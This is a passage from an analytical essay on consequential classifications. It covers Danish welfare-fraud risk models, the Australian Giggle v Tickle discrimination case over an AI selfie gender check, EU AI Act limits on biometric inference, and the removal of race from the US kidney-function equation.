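Recipients may also have objections that removing bias from the model cannot answer. Someone who complains that the model investigates migrants too often wants a better balance between groups, and reweighting the data might provide it. But reweighting would not help someone who thinks they should not be scored for fraud at all because they have done nothing suspicious. They object to treating people who need benefits as suspects, and a perfectly balanced model would do that to every group equally. A third person might accept the scoring but object that honest mistakes count as fraud. The city could satisfy that person only by changing the labels, which is a different task from removing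 bias.

So fixing bias answers only some of the objections to the category "suspicious". The remaining objections need not prevail, because a city may reasonably decide that it has to check some claims and that people who receive public money must put up with the checks. But the city then owes those people an argument for checking, and it can't make that argument with statistics about fairness between groups.

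### The case for choosing by risk

The argument for risk models starts from the fact that no country can investigate everyone. Each country has to select people somehow, and the alternatives to a model also have serious faults.

Tip-offs, the oldest method, sometimes contain real evidence missing from official registers, such as a partner who has moved in without changing address, but they also reflect whom the neighbours dislike. People with disabilities told Amnesty about "sheet looking", their name for investigations into who is sleeping in whose bed, which can begin with a neighbour's report. Braun and colleagues could test Rotterdam's model for prejudice by running it once with a male claimant and once with a female one, but nobody can run that test on a malicious neighbour.

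The Danish agency also says the Joint Data Unit was created partly for consistency, so that checks would be the same wherever a person lives instead of being left to each municipality. It argues too that a model spares most people any contact with an investigator. In the check on pensioners abroad, the computer ruled out 98% of them immediately. Amnesty describes the same process as the surveillance of millions of people to find a few dozen cases, which is also accurate. Whether the process is proportionate depends on how much it matters that a computer compares people's records if no official ever looks at the result.

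Benefit checks can recover large sums. The pension check led to 36 decisions in 2023, worth 9.2 million kroner in total, or about 256,000 kroner each, and by mid-November the total for 2024 had reached 12.5 million. Calvert (2026) reports in *Nu klapper fælden* that the municipality of Vesthimmerland reviewed 641 cases in 2025, found wrongful payments in 131 (about 20%) and saved nearly 11 million kroner. We can learn little about models from the 20% rate without a breakdown of how the municipality chose its cases.

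Random checks are the fairest method in one sense, since everyone runs the same risk of being investigated. They also burden far more innocent people. If officials were wrongly paying 5% of those who claim a single person's supplement, they would have to investigate about 2,700 people at random to find the 135 cases that the "Really Single" model led to in 2023. With the model, they opened 292 investigations. If the true rate were 30%, though, random checks would need only 450, and the model's advantage would be much smaller.

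Nobody can calculate the real advantage without the true rate, which only random checks can reliably provide. The case for risk selection is strongest if officials also check a small random sample. A Copenhagen fraud official told Amnesty that the cases from the agency's models turned out "more often than not" to involve no fraud, and suspected that the models' designers had never worked on cases. But the agency's control team wanted more cases from the models. A random sample could help settle that disagreement. It could also show whether three-generation homes really have more false claims than other homes, or are just less common in Denmark.

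## Who counts as a woman: the AI selfie check in Giggle v Tickle

An investigator can usually find out whether a Danish pensioner lives alone by visiting. But in an Australian lawsuit over a women-only app, the two sides agreed on most of the facts and still disagreed about whether one of the app's users was a woman.

The Giggle app offered private messages, discussion groups, roommate and job searches, and lesbian dating. It had about 20,000 users by September 2021. New users had to upload a selfie, and software estimated from the photo whether the person was female.

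Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, joined Giggle in February 2021. She was male at birth, had lived as a woman since about 2017, had surgery in 2019 and received a new birth certificate in 2020 recording her sex as female. The software accepted her selfie. About seven months later Giggle's founder, Sall Grover, looked at the same photograph, took Tickle for a man and blocked the account, though Grover later had no memory of doing so. Tickle sued for discrimination and won in *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Bromwich, 2024). The judgment was the first court test of Australia's sex discrimination law since Parliament amended it in 2013, according to *Tickle v Giggle*, an article in the law journal LSJ.

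### What the parties believe

Pronouns were also in dispute. Bromwich called Tickle "she" because of the new birth certificate, while Grover's side denied every allegation that described Tickle as a woman.

Tickle regards herself as a woman and prefers to say so without adding "transgender". But her legal claim required her to describe herself as a transgender woman, because she argued that Giggle had treated her worse than a cisgender woman, meaning a woman whose gender matches the sex registered at her birth. A month before joining Giggle, she had argued with Grover on Twitter about a women's sea bath in Sydney. Tickle wrote that trans women are "morally and legally women" and that swimming in public was terrifying for them.

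Grover believes that a woman is an adult human female and that neither surgery nor a certificate can change a person's sex. She thought of the app after therapy for sexual abuse and wanted a place where women could get support without harassment from men. In the Twitter exchange, she told Tickle that she had "a lot of empathy" for trans women, but said that changing the rules of female spaces was unfair to the women who value them. Bromwich accepted that Grover sincerely believed this and did not act out of malice.

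The Australian Human Rights Commission's Sex Discrimination Commissioner advised the court on the law without appearing for either side. In the commission's *Full Federal Court finds two acts of direct discrimination* (2026), Commissioner Anna Cody said the law's protections "extend to all women, including transgender women". The commission also accepts that the law allows people to exclude others by sex or gender identity in some settings, such as sports where strength matters.

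### What the selfie software measured

A gender classifier finds the face in a photograph, converts it into numbers and produces a score by comparing these with patterns learned from faces that someone has labelled "male" or "female". It receives no information about the person's birth, identity or documents, so "female" means roughly "resembles the faces labelled female".

Giggle bought its classifier from Kairos, which offered "gender detection" with a stated accuracy of 94%. Grover said she had selected this accuracy so that women with poor photographs would not be shut out. Strictly, a deployer selects a threshold, which determines the accuracy. Bromwich accepted that Giggle had deliberately set the software below its maximum reliability because it preferred admitting doubtful cases to rejecting women.

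Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the software admits anyone with a "female" score of at least 0.5. If it rejects 60 of the women and admits 60 of the men, it is 94% accurate. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might cut the number of rejected women to 20 and raise the number of admitted men to 130. Accuracy would fall to 92.5%, but someone who thinks rejecting a woman is a much worse mistake than admitting a man would still prefer the lower threshold.

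The setting also made a second check necessary. Grover estimated that between 50 and 5,000 people tried to join each day. If 5,000 men applied in one day, the lower threshold in this example would let in 650. So Grover, her mother and a friend took turns reviewing the selfies the software had accepted, and blocked anyone who looked male to them.

Grover called the software "the digital equivalent of what human beings do every day in perceiving sex". That is a fair description, and it also shows the weakness of the check. She wanted to know users' sex at birth, and both the software and the reviewers used appearance as a proxy for it. The proxy works for most people, but it can fail in several ways:

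- A transgender woman whom strangers take to be female from birth would pass both checks, although Grover's rule excluded her.
- A transgender man with a beard would probably fail them, although Grover testified that the app was open to transgender men.
- A woman with masculine features might fail them too, although everyone in the lawsuit would agree that she is a woman.

Grover's own category had also changed. In a July 2020 blog post, she wrote that she had at first wanted to admit "transitioned" transgender women but not those who only identified as women. By about June 2020, Giggle had decided to admit no transgender women. Giggle could not have enforced either rule by adjusting the threshold, because the software had no information about who had transitioned.

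Checking birth certificates would have been more intrusive and would have admitted Tickle. It is hard to think of a practical test for sex at birth that an app could give to thousands of strangers, which helps explain why Grover relied on faces.

### How often such software is wrong

Researchers had criticised gender classifiers before Giggle existed. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed 58 papers on automated gender recognition and found that about 95% treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as physiological. Keyes argued that these assumptions had excluded transgender people from the start, and that better accuracy would therefore not fix the problem.

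*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' classifiers on photographs of African and European parliamentarians. The worst error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, while no product exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, ran the same test on Kairos's classifier. Its error rate was 6.6% overall, close to the 6% implied by the 94% accuracy mentioned in court, but 22.5% for darker-skinned women. At that rate, an app would turn away 225 of every 1,000 such women, none of whom Grover meant to exclude. Giggle's lenient setting would have reduced the number, but nobody at the trial established by how much.

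Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker studied how classifiers label transgender people in *How Computers See Gender* (2019). They collected 2,450 Instagram portraits whose owners had added a hashtag such as "#woman" or "#transman", and ran them through classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the classifiers matched the owner's description for 98.3% of women, 97.6% of men, 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. The classifiers were wrong about every non-binary person, because they could only answer "male" or "female".

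The software's acceptance of Tickle was therefore the usual result for a trans woman. Whether it was correct depends on which label is treated as correct for trans women. Scheuerman and colleagues used "female", so they counted the classifiers as right 87.3% of the time. Someone who shares Grover's definition would count those same answers as errors.

These figures are seven or eight years old, and the people who tag their portraits on Instagram may not look like trans people in general. Google has since stopped labelling people in photographs as "man" or "woman", saying in 2020 that appearance does not reveal gender, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender estimation from its face analysis service. Newer classifiers probably make fewer mistakes with darker-skinned women, which is an improvement by any definition.

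### The trial: a condition about looks

Australia's Sex Discrimination Act forbids both direct and indirect discrimination based on gender identity. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their gender identity or a characteristic generally associated with it. Indirect discrimination means imposing a condition that disadvantages people of a particular gender identity, even if it applies to everyone.

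Bromwich rejected the claim of direct discrimination because Tickle had not proved that Grover knew Tickle was transgender. Grover had been going through large numbers of selfies quickly, and nothing in Tickle's profile mentioned being transgender. The claim of indirect discrimination succeeded, regardless of what Grover knew, because Giggle required its users to look like cisgender women in a photograph, which was harder for transgender women. Bromwich awarded Tickle A$10,000.

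Giggle's main defence was that it had excluded Tickle for her sex, not her gender identity. Bromwich held that "sex" in the Act is not fixed at birth. In 2013 Parliament had repealed the Act's definitions of "man" and "woman", partly so that nobody would read them as excluding transgender women. He held that Tickle's updated certificate was enough to make her legally female. He found that a report on the biology of sex by one of Giggle's experts did not help, because the legal definition was not confined to biology.

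Giggle also argued that the app was a "special measure", the Act's term for a step that favours one group to achieve real equality. Bromwich thought this argument might well have defeated a claim by a cisgender man. But he held that a measure to make women equal with men protects its maker only against complaints of sex discrimination, not gender identity discrimination.

Another defence to indirect discrimination is that the condition is reasonable in the circumstances, which the person who imposes it has to prove. Giggle's lawyers mentioned this defence only in closing and did not develop it, and the appeal judges refused to let them raise it later. So no court weighed the harassment that women face online against the disadvantage to transgender women.

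### The appeal: appearance as part of gender identity

Both sides appealed. In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, decided on 15 May 2026, Perry, Abraham and Kennett (2026) upheld the result for a different reason. They found two acts of direct discrimination, one when Grover removed Tickle and another when she refused to readmit her.

The Act's definition of gender identity expressly includes a person's "appearance or mannerisms". Grover argued that the term covers only how people see themselves, but Justice Perry, who wrote the reasons on this point, held that the Act also forbids treating people worse for looks generally associated with transgender women, such as features that suggest they were born male. Grover testified that she would have seen the photograph and "just gone, Male, and blocked".

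On this reading it didn't matter whether Grover knew that Tickle was transgender. Perry gave several reasons, including that people should not have to disclose their gender identity to gain protection. She also pointed out that Grover considers transgender women to be men. If the law required such knowledge, people who reject the category "transgender woman" could escape liability by saying they had only ever seen a man.

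Requiring knowledge of a person's gender identity would have made direct discrimination by software very hard to prove, because a classifier has no information about anyone's gender identity. The judges did not rule on what would have followed if the software had rejected Tickle, and they relied partly on Giggle's policy of excluding transgender women. A company with no such policy might still win, but it could not rely solely on the software's lack of that information.

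Tickle emailed Grover in October 2021 as if the block were a technical fault, and Grover answered, "I am so sorry for this!" and promised to look into it personally. Grover then looked up the selfie, saw what she took to be a man, refused to readmit Tickle and blocked Tickle's phone number. Perry inferred that the photograph had changed Grover's mind.

Appealing to Giggle could not have helped Tickle much. Grover said that when people wrote in, Giggle looked at their selfies again and asked for another picture if the first was ambiguous. This could correct a mistake about how someone looked, but it could not resolve a complaint that transgender women belong in the category of women. Grover also admitted that staff deleted or ignored many of the messages.

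The hardest part of the reasoning is deciding whom to compare Tickle with. Under the Act, direct discrimination means treating someone worse than a person with a different gender identity in similar circumstances. Grover's side said the right comparison was with a cisgender man, whom she would also have removed, so Tickle was not treated worse for being transgender. Perry instead compared Tickle with a cisgender woman, whom Grover would have kept. Perry argued that the comparison with a man would repeat the discrimination, because it treats a transgender woman according to her sex at birth.

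This choice nearly decides the case, and it is hard to make without a view on whether Tickle belongs with the women or the men, which was the question in dispute. Perry based her answer on the wording and purpose of the 2013 amendments, as a judge should. It is a good answer about what Parliament meant, but Grover has no reason to accept it as an answer about what a woman is. The judges did not ask her to, and they stressed in the Federal Court of Australia's summary, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), that they had no power to rule on whether the law was desirable. Perry also found it unnecessary to decide what "sex" means in the Act, although Abraham and Kennett wrote that the Act does not treat sex as binary and that, in ordinary usage, sex can change.

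The judges raised the damages to A$20,000. Of this, A$8,000 was for Grover's aggravating conduct, which included public statements against Tickle and "language which portrayed Ms Tickle as a predatory male", according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026).

For other women-only services, the change from indirect to direct discrimination probably matters more than the money. The defence of reasonableness applies only to indirect discrimination, so a company that copied Giggle's policy could no longer argue that its rule was reasonable and would have to fit one of the Act's exceptions. The commission says that these allow women's refuges, for example, and that it can grant exemptions for up to five years. It refused the Lesbian Action Group an exemption to hold events without transgender women, but the group won a Federal Court challenge over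 that refusal in April 2026.

### The High Court's refusal

The May judgment stands because the High Court of Australia refused Grover permission to appeal. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) reports the 10 September 2026 refusal with disappointment. Grover had argued that the judgment "disregards biological reality" and endangers women's access to single-sex services, according to IBTimes UK's *Female-Only App Founder Launches New Court Fight After Trans Inclusion Ruling*. The judges said that an appeal based on errors in reading the Act had "insufficient prospects of success", according to The Catholic Herald's *High court rejects Sall Grover’s appeal in transgender discrimination case*.

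Grover now says that only politicians can restore women's "sex-based rights", and the opposition's spokeswoman on women had already called in May for a review of the Act. Tickle could challenge Giggle's definition of the category in court. Grover is also challenging a definition, but it is Parliament's, and the courts could not change it for her.

### The same answer under British law

Thirteen months before the Australian appeal ruling, the UK Supreme Court interpreted a different statute the opposite way. In *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* (April 2025), a campaign group challenged official guidance on a Scottish law meant to put more women on public boards. The guidance counted a transgender woman as a woman if she held a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal sex for many purposes. The court ruled unanimously that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality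 Act 2010 refer to biological sex, and that a certificate does not change a person's sex under the Act.

The judges reasoned that the words had to mean the same thing throughout the Act, and that its rules on pregnancy make sense only if "woman" refers to biological sex. They added that recognising certificates would divide transgender women into those with a certificate and those without, and an employer or a service could not tell the two groups apart. They also emphasised that the Act still protects transgender people, because it forbids discrimination on the separate ground of gender reassignment.

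The table shows the result of each test for Tickle and for a hypothetical transgender man with a beard and a birth certificate that now records him as male.

| Test | What decides | Tickle | The transgender man |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selfie software | Resemblance to faces labelled "female" | Female | Probably male |
| Grover's review | How the selfie looked to her | Male | Probably male |
| Grover's rule | Sex at birth | Male | Female |
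| Bromwich's reading of the Australian Act | Several factors, here the certificate | Female | Male |
| The UK Supreme Court's reading of the Equality Act | Biological sex | Male | Female |

If the software classifies Tickle as "female", the result agrees with Bromwich's reading of Australian law but conflicts with the British Act. An American federal agency would have to follow President Trump's order on "gender ideology", which, like the British Act, goes by sex. A supplier that sells one classifier in all three countries cannot make "female" legally correct in each of them.

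The British ruling would not automatically have made Giggle lawful in Britain. A service there must meet the Equality Act's conditions for being single-sex, and excluding transgender people must be a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A face check that also turned away many women would be harder to defend as proportionate.

The judges in the two cases were interpreting different statutes, so their rulings are not opposite answers to what a woman is. The Australian Parliament had deleted its definitions of "man" and "woman" and included appearance in its definition of gender identity, while the British Act defines a woman as a female of any age and protects gender reassignment separately. Neither court tried to settle the wider philosophical argument about social categories.

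### What the EU bans inferring from a face

The EU has taken another approach and restricted what a system may infer. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as facial features, in order to infer any of the following:

- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation

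Sex and gender identity are not on the list. The omission was almost certainly deliberate, because the Act's preamble mentions sex, along with age and hair colour, as something biometric systems may sort people by. Campaign groups including Access Now and All Out had asked for a ban on automated recognition of both gender and sexual orientation, but legislators adopted only the ban on recognising sexual orientation.

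A selfie check like Giggle's would therefore not fall under this ban. But if Giggle had used the same selfies to guess which users were lesbians, for its dating section, the ban would apply. The Act also treats systems as "high-risk" if they infer sensitive or protected characteristics from biometric data. Sex is a protected characteristic in EU law, so a gender check would probably be high-risk, and its makers would have to test and document it.

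There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. A guess about someone's sexual orientation can expose a secret and put the person in danger. Most people don't keep their sex secret, and software that estimates it has harmless uses, such as measuring how much time women get to speak on television. Transgender people are an exception, since a wrong guess can shut them out of a service or reveal something they had kept private. The legislators seem to have considered how much harm an inference does to most people, which is very little for a guess about sex.

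## Race in the kidney function equation, and how it was removed

Until 2021, American laboratories routinely used a patient's race to estimate how well the kidneys were working. Their ordinary laboratory software ran a statistical formula that researchers had fitted to patient data in 2009. Although the formula was not a learning system, it sorted people by race and affected how soon they could get a transplant. Its use of race is a rare example of a consequential classification that people openly challenged and managed to change.

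Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. A rate above 90 millilitres per minute is normal for adults under 60, and patients below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant. Both figures are from *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), a briefing for the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant policy. Measuring the rate directly means infusing a chemical into the blood and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories usually estimate the rate instead from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle and builds up when the kidneys fail.

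### One blood test, two results

The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group, published the 2009 equation. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The "e" stands for "estimated". For women the equation uses 0.7 in place of 0.9 and adds a factor of 1.018. The group's 2021 equation has the same form but no term for race:

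eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

An American patient on the transplant list starts to gain waiting time when the estimate is 20 or below or when dialysis starts, whichever is earlier. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who is offered a kidney. The table gives the estimates for a 50-year-old man at three creatinine levels.

| Creatinine | 2009, not recorded as Black | 2009, recorded as Black | 2021, everyone |
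|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| 3.7 | 18.0 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| 4.0 | 16.3 | 18.9 | 17.4 |

Under the old equation, a white man with a blood test result of 3.7 could start gaining waiting time, but a Black man with the same result could not. The Black man had to wait until his estimate before the multiplier fell to about 17.3, because 17.3 × 1.159 is about 20. If that estimate was falling by 2 a year, he started about 16 months later than the white man.

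### Where the multiplier came from

CKD-EPI pooled ten studies in which 8,254 people, about 2,600 of them Black, had their GFR measured directly. The researchers then used regression, which finds the formula that best fits a set of data, to predict measured GFR from creatinine, age, sex and race. Black participants' measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex, which is where 1.159 comes from.

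An older equation raised Black patients' estimates by 21.2%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration*. The size of the adjustment therefore depended on which people the researchers studied and how they built the equation.

*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts that researchers suggested Black people had more muscle on average and so produced more creatinine. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* objects that this explanation presumed a racial difference in the first place. The regression result doesn't depend on the explanation, since it describes an average in the data whatever its cause. But the equation gave a slight Black woman and a Black weightlifter the same multiplier, and without knowing the cause of the average difference, a doctor could not tell which Black patients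 the adjustment suited.

It was also unclear who counted as Black. In most of the studies, participants reported their own race. Hospital laboratory reports typically gave two figures, one for people who identified as Black or African American and one for everyone else, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). Whoever read the report had to choose between them, perhaps based on the patient's own description, an old record or the patient's appearance.

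A patient with one Black and one white parent could have disputed that choice, challenging how the category was applied. If the man with creatinine of 3.7 had persuaded his doctor to use the lower figure, he would have qualified for waiting time. But he would have had to deny being Black, and every other Black patient with his results would still have had to wait. The campaign that succeeded challenged the category itself.

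### Students, doctors and a task force

Medical students, especially Black students, led the campaign at UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, according to AJMC's *UW Medical Students Force Change to Key Kidney Measure to End Disparity*. UW Medicine stopped using race in the estimate in 2020. Several other institutions chose the simplest option and gave everyone the figure for non-Black patients.

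Specialists disagreed sharply over removing race from the equation. Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney doctor who wanted it removed, recalled "a really heated battle" in an interview for *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes how some doctors saw removal as an unscientific concession to racial justice campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to divide humanity into "Black" and "not Black".

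In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. It considered 26 approaches and took testimony from patients and trainees as well as experts, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. In 2021 it recommended that American laboratories adopt the new CKD-EPI equation and make more use of a second blood test, which measures the protein cystatin C.

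The researchers made the new equation by rerunning the regression on the same 8,254 people without race as a variable. The resulting curve falls between the two old ones, which is why the man with creatinine of 3.7 gets 19.1 instead of 18.0 or 20.8. Its position depends on the mix of people in the data. When the researchers varied the weight of the Black participants from 0% to 100%, the errors moved from one group to the other, but the gap between the groups stayed the same.

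The critics had some advantages over the people whom Denmark's fraud models flag. The equation was public and short, so anyone with a calculator could work out how the multiplier changed a particular patient's estimate. Researchers can also measure GFR directly, which gave the critics a fact to argue about, whereas no comparable measurement could settle whether grandparents belong to a household.

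### Where the errors went

However, the measurements did not clearly support the critics. CKD-EPI tested the equations on 4,050 people from other studies, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
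| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

The 2021 equation is race-neutral in the sense that it does not take race as an input, but its errors differ by race more than the old equation's did. Leaving the race multiplier out of the old equation put nearly all the error on Black patients, while the 2021 equation splits the error almost evenly between Black and non-Black patients.

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues for keeping race because the old equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured kidney function, which is what most people would want from a fair test. He also warns that the new equation is projected to remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults.

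That figure may be too high. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites another projection, in which the total number of American adults with the disease falls by 2.7 million, from 29.6 million to 26.9 million. Both projections can be right only if about 2.8 million Black adults would gain a diagnosis. But even leaving out the multiplier altogether would add only about 981,000, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, so the two projections probably use different data or definitions. Still, both imply that well over a million people would lose the diagnosis, and some of them have failing kidneys.

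Transplant candidates who are not Black also lose a little waiting time under the new equation. In the first table, a white man with creatinine of 3.5 qualified for waiting time under the old equation, at 19.2, but does not under the new one, at 20.4. If his kidney function is falling at the rate in the earlier example, he reaches 20 about seven months later than he would have under the old equation, and this delay is part of how the new equation gives the two men the same result.

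The best reply to Williams is that CKD-EPI tested few Black people with advanced kidney disease. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, so the errors in the table come mostly from people who were far from needing a transplant. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* looked at Black patients with a measured GFR between 15 and 45. The 2009 equation overestimated their kidney function by 3.1 on average with the multiplier and underestimated it by 1.7 without it. The 2021 equation gives results roughly 5% higher than the version without the multiplier, which would bring the average estimate very close to the measured average. So the old equation may have been fairer across the whole population and still worse for the sickest Black patients.

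This evidence comes from a single group of patients, and laboratories measure GFR differently. When CKD-EPI corrected for those differences, the 2009 equation no longer overestimated Black participants' kidney function, but it underestimated everyone else's, so the gap of about 3 between the groups remained. Campaigners often say simply that the multiplier "overestimated" Black patients' kidney function, but that claim is less certain than the gap.

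Another reply is that the two kinds of error cause different harms. A patient whose result is too high may see a specialist too late, while one whose result is too low may get too small a dose of a drug or not get it at all. Weighing these harms against each other is a value judgment, as it is when setting any threshold. A patient who needs a transplant and one who needs chemotherapy could reasonably prefer errors in opposite directions. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates to be used in medication decisions too.

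Some researchers think the new equation's error helps Black patients where they most need it. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* reports that kidney disease seems to progress faster in Black patients, and that they often reach a transplant centre later. A slightly low estimate would then get them onto the transplant list at about the right time. But if faster progression is a reason to list someone earlier, the listing rule could account for it directly, for patients of any race. The error also affects drug doses, where faster progression is no reason to underestimate kidney function.

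Measuring cystatin C can avoid much of this dispute. All kinds of cells produce it, so its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does, and equations that use it work about as well without race as with it. In CKD-EPI's tests, the equation that combined creatinine with cystatin C and left out race was more accurate than the creatinine equations without race, and the gap between the groups was smaller. Race had served as a proxy for whatever makes creatinine misleading in some people, and a second blood test reduces the need for that proxy. However, the cystatin C test costs more, and many laboratories don't offer it.

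### Why Europe kept the old equation

Many European bodies also stopped using race but didn't adopt the American replacement. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation without the figure for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes. The federation's reason is that Black people are a smaller share of Europe's population. It also recommends using cystatin C more.

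This makes sense for the European majority, because the 2009 equation is more accurate than the 2021 one for people who are not Black. Switching would spread the error by making most patients' estimates worse, but keeping the 2009 equation leaves all of it with the Black minority. If the American figures hold in Europe, a Black patient in Paris typically gets an estimate about 7 too low.

The multiplier may not hold outside the United States, since it came from American data and "Black" covers different populations on each continent. A Dutch study, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, compared residents of different origins. With the multiplier, estimates were 3.2 higher for people of Ghanaian origin than for people of non-African descent, and 4.6 higher for African Surinamese people. Without the multiplier, or with the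 2021 equation, both groups' estimates were about 9 to 10 lower than those of people of non-African descent. These comparisons are between estimates, so they can't show which equation is closest to actual kidney function. The 2009 and 2021 equations agreed on who had chronic kidney disease in at least 98.9% of cases, so the choice between them made little difference to diagnoses.

The European Kidney Function Consortium has built an equation for all ages. According to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, the data used to build it included no Black patients, though a later version based on cystatin C included some. An equation built without data from Black patients doesn't need a category for them, but its makers also can't know how well it works for them.

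### Giving back the waiting time

OPTN banned race-based estimates of kidney function from 27 July 2022. The ban helped future patients, but Black candidates already on the list had started accruing waiting time late. In December 2022 OPTN's board voted unanimously to backdate their waiting time, and the rule took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

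Candidates qualify if OPTN's computer system lists them as Black or African American and an old test shows an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or below without race. Poff gives the example of a patient whose estimate falls from 22 to 19. A patient whose estimate falls from 14 to 11 does not qualify on the basis of that test, because both figures are below the threshold. The laboratory reports that gave both figures already contained the proof candidates needed.

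OPTN's committees did not specify which race-neutral formula hospitals should use. The choice could matter a good deal to a Black man of 50 whose old test showed creatinine of 3.5, for an original estimate of 22.3. His waiting time starts from the date of that test if the hospital leaves out the multiplier, which gives 19.2, but not if it uses the 2021 equation, which gives 20.4.

The committees had first proposed to make the corrections voluntary because they feared that hospitals with long lists would object to the work. Most public comments on this point asked for a requirement instead, and the committees agreed. They also required hospitals to write to every kidney candidate twice, once before checking the list and once with the result. Precious McCowan, who had received a kidney, sat on one of the committees. Patients' objections changed a binding rule and a patient helped to write it,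 which is much closer to standing than anything the developers of language models have offered the public.

The correction still depended on the racial category whose effects it was meant to repair. Patients could not qualify if their registration did not list them as Black, even if their doctor had used the higher figure. A remedy that avoided this would be hard to design, because only people whom someone had classified as Black had lost waiting time.

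### What happened to the patients

By June 2025, 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, according to a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues summarised in HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black* (2026). The median credit was 1.7 years. The total was 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years per person, so some candidates must have gained far more than the median.

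Khazanchi and colleagues compared the trend in transplants before and after the correction began. The rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. It rose by 0.6 among all other candidates, which could easily be due to chance. Both rates then declined slowly at the same pace, so Black candidates kept their gain relative to the others.

Oza reports that an editorial published with the study called the result a rebuttal of "zero-sum concerns". That seems too strong, because a kidney can go to only one person and moving some people up a list moves others down. Khazanchi warned that other patients may have been unaffected only because more kidneys became available.

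OPTN's own figures support the warning. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after. Total kidney transplants rose from 49,296 to 54,621, and transplants to Black patients rose from 13,993 to 16,488, or from 28.4% to 30.2% of the total. If the share had stayed the same, Black patients would have received about 980 fewer kidneys, and other patients about 980 more. White patients also received more kidneys than before, but fewer than they would have with their old share. Someone who thinks Black patients had wrongly lost their place will see this shift as the point of the policy, but it still disadvantages the other patients.

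Not all of the change is due to the new rules. The chance that a Black candidate would get a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose by 3.2 percentage points, but it rose just as much for Asian candidates, who received no correction. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every group. Better evidence for an effect of the rules is that the share of Black candidates who qualified by starting dialysis fell from 63% before the ban to 52% afterwards, so more of them were gaining waiting time before their kidneys failed completely.

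The correction also missed candidates who had no old test result to support backdating their waiting time, and people who had died before they reached the list. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes research by Jesse Schold, which found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year and that the share varied between centres. Schold suspects that patients with better access to care had more old tests to draw on.

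### Race elsewhere in medicine and in fairness research

The National Kidney Foundation also successfully lobbied to remove race from the index that rates donated kidneys, which had given lower ratings to kidneys from African American donors. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have stopped using race-based tools, but Oza reports that dozens of these tools remain. Khazanchi has called for a remedy for race-based lung tests, which affect how much compensation injured workers receive.

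Computer scientists who test AI models for bias also use racial categories, usually with less debate than the kidney specialists had. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) argues that fairness researchers tend to treat race as a single variable with a few values, and the groups as interchangeable. They often adopt a set of categories without considering its history or whether it suits the question. The paper recommends that researchers explain which categories they chose and how they measured them.

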